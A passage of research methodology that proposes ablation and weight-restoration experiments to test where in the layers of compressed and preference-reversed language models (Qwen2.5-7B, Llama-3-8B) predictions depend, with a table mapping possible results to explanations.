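To test the same hypothesis in reverse, the experimenter would cut all six windows, restore one at a time, and compare which high-dip items the model gets right again. The comparison would be among items that the compressed model gets wrong by similar amounts.

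The experimenter should fix the windows, the scoring rule and any normalisation of the dips before looking at the results, since some of Deng's findings on the vignettes depended on normalisation. The possible results would then support different conclusions:

| Effect of the dip at equal margins | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Close to zero in every window | The margin accounts for the dip's predictions |
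| Positive and similar in every window | High-dip items are vulnerable to structural damage anywhere |
| Larger in late windows under truncation only | The particular components removed matter |
| Larger in late windows under both kinds of cut, with matching restoration results | High-dip items depend specifically on late layers |

Studying storage requires a different experiment, and the two models that Deng trained to reverse a preference are a good starting point. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to override its old preference late, and its commit depth moved from 52% to 64%. Llama-3-8B seemed to rewrite the preference in the middle layers, with commit depth moving slightly earlier, from 44% to 41%.

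An experimenter could restore the original weights in either the late or the middle layers of each trained model. If Deng is right, the old preference should return in Qwen mainly when the late layers are restored, and in Llama mainly when the middle layers are. That would be a double dissociation in Teuber's sense, with opposite results at two known locations.
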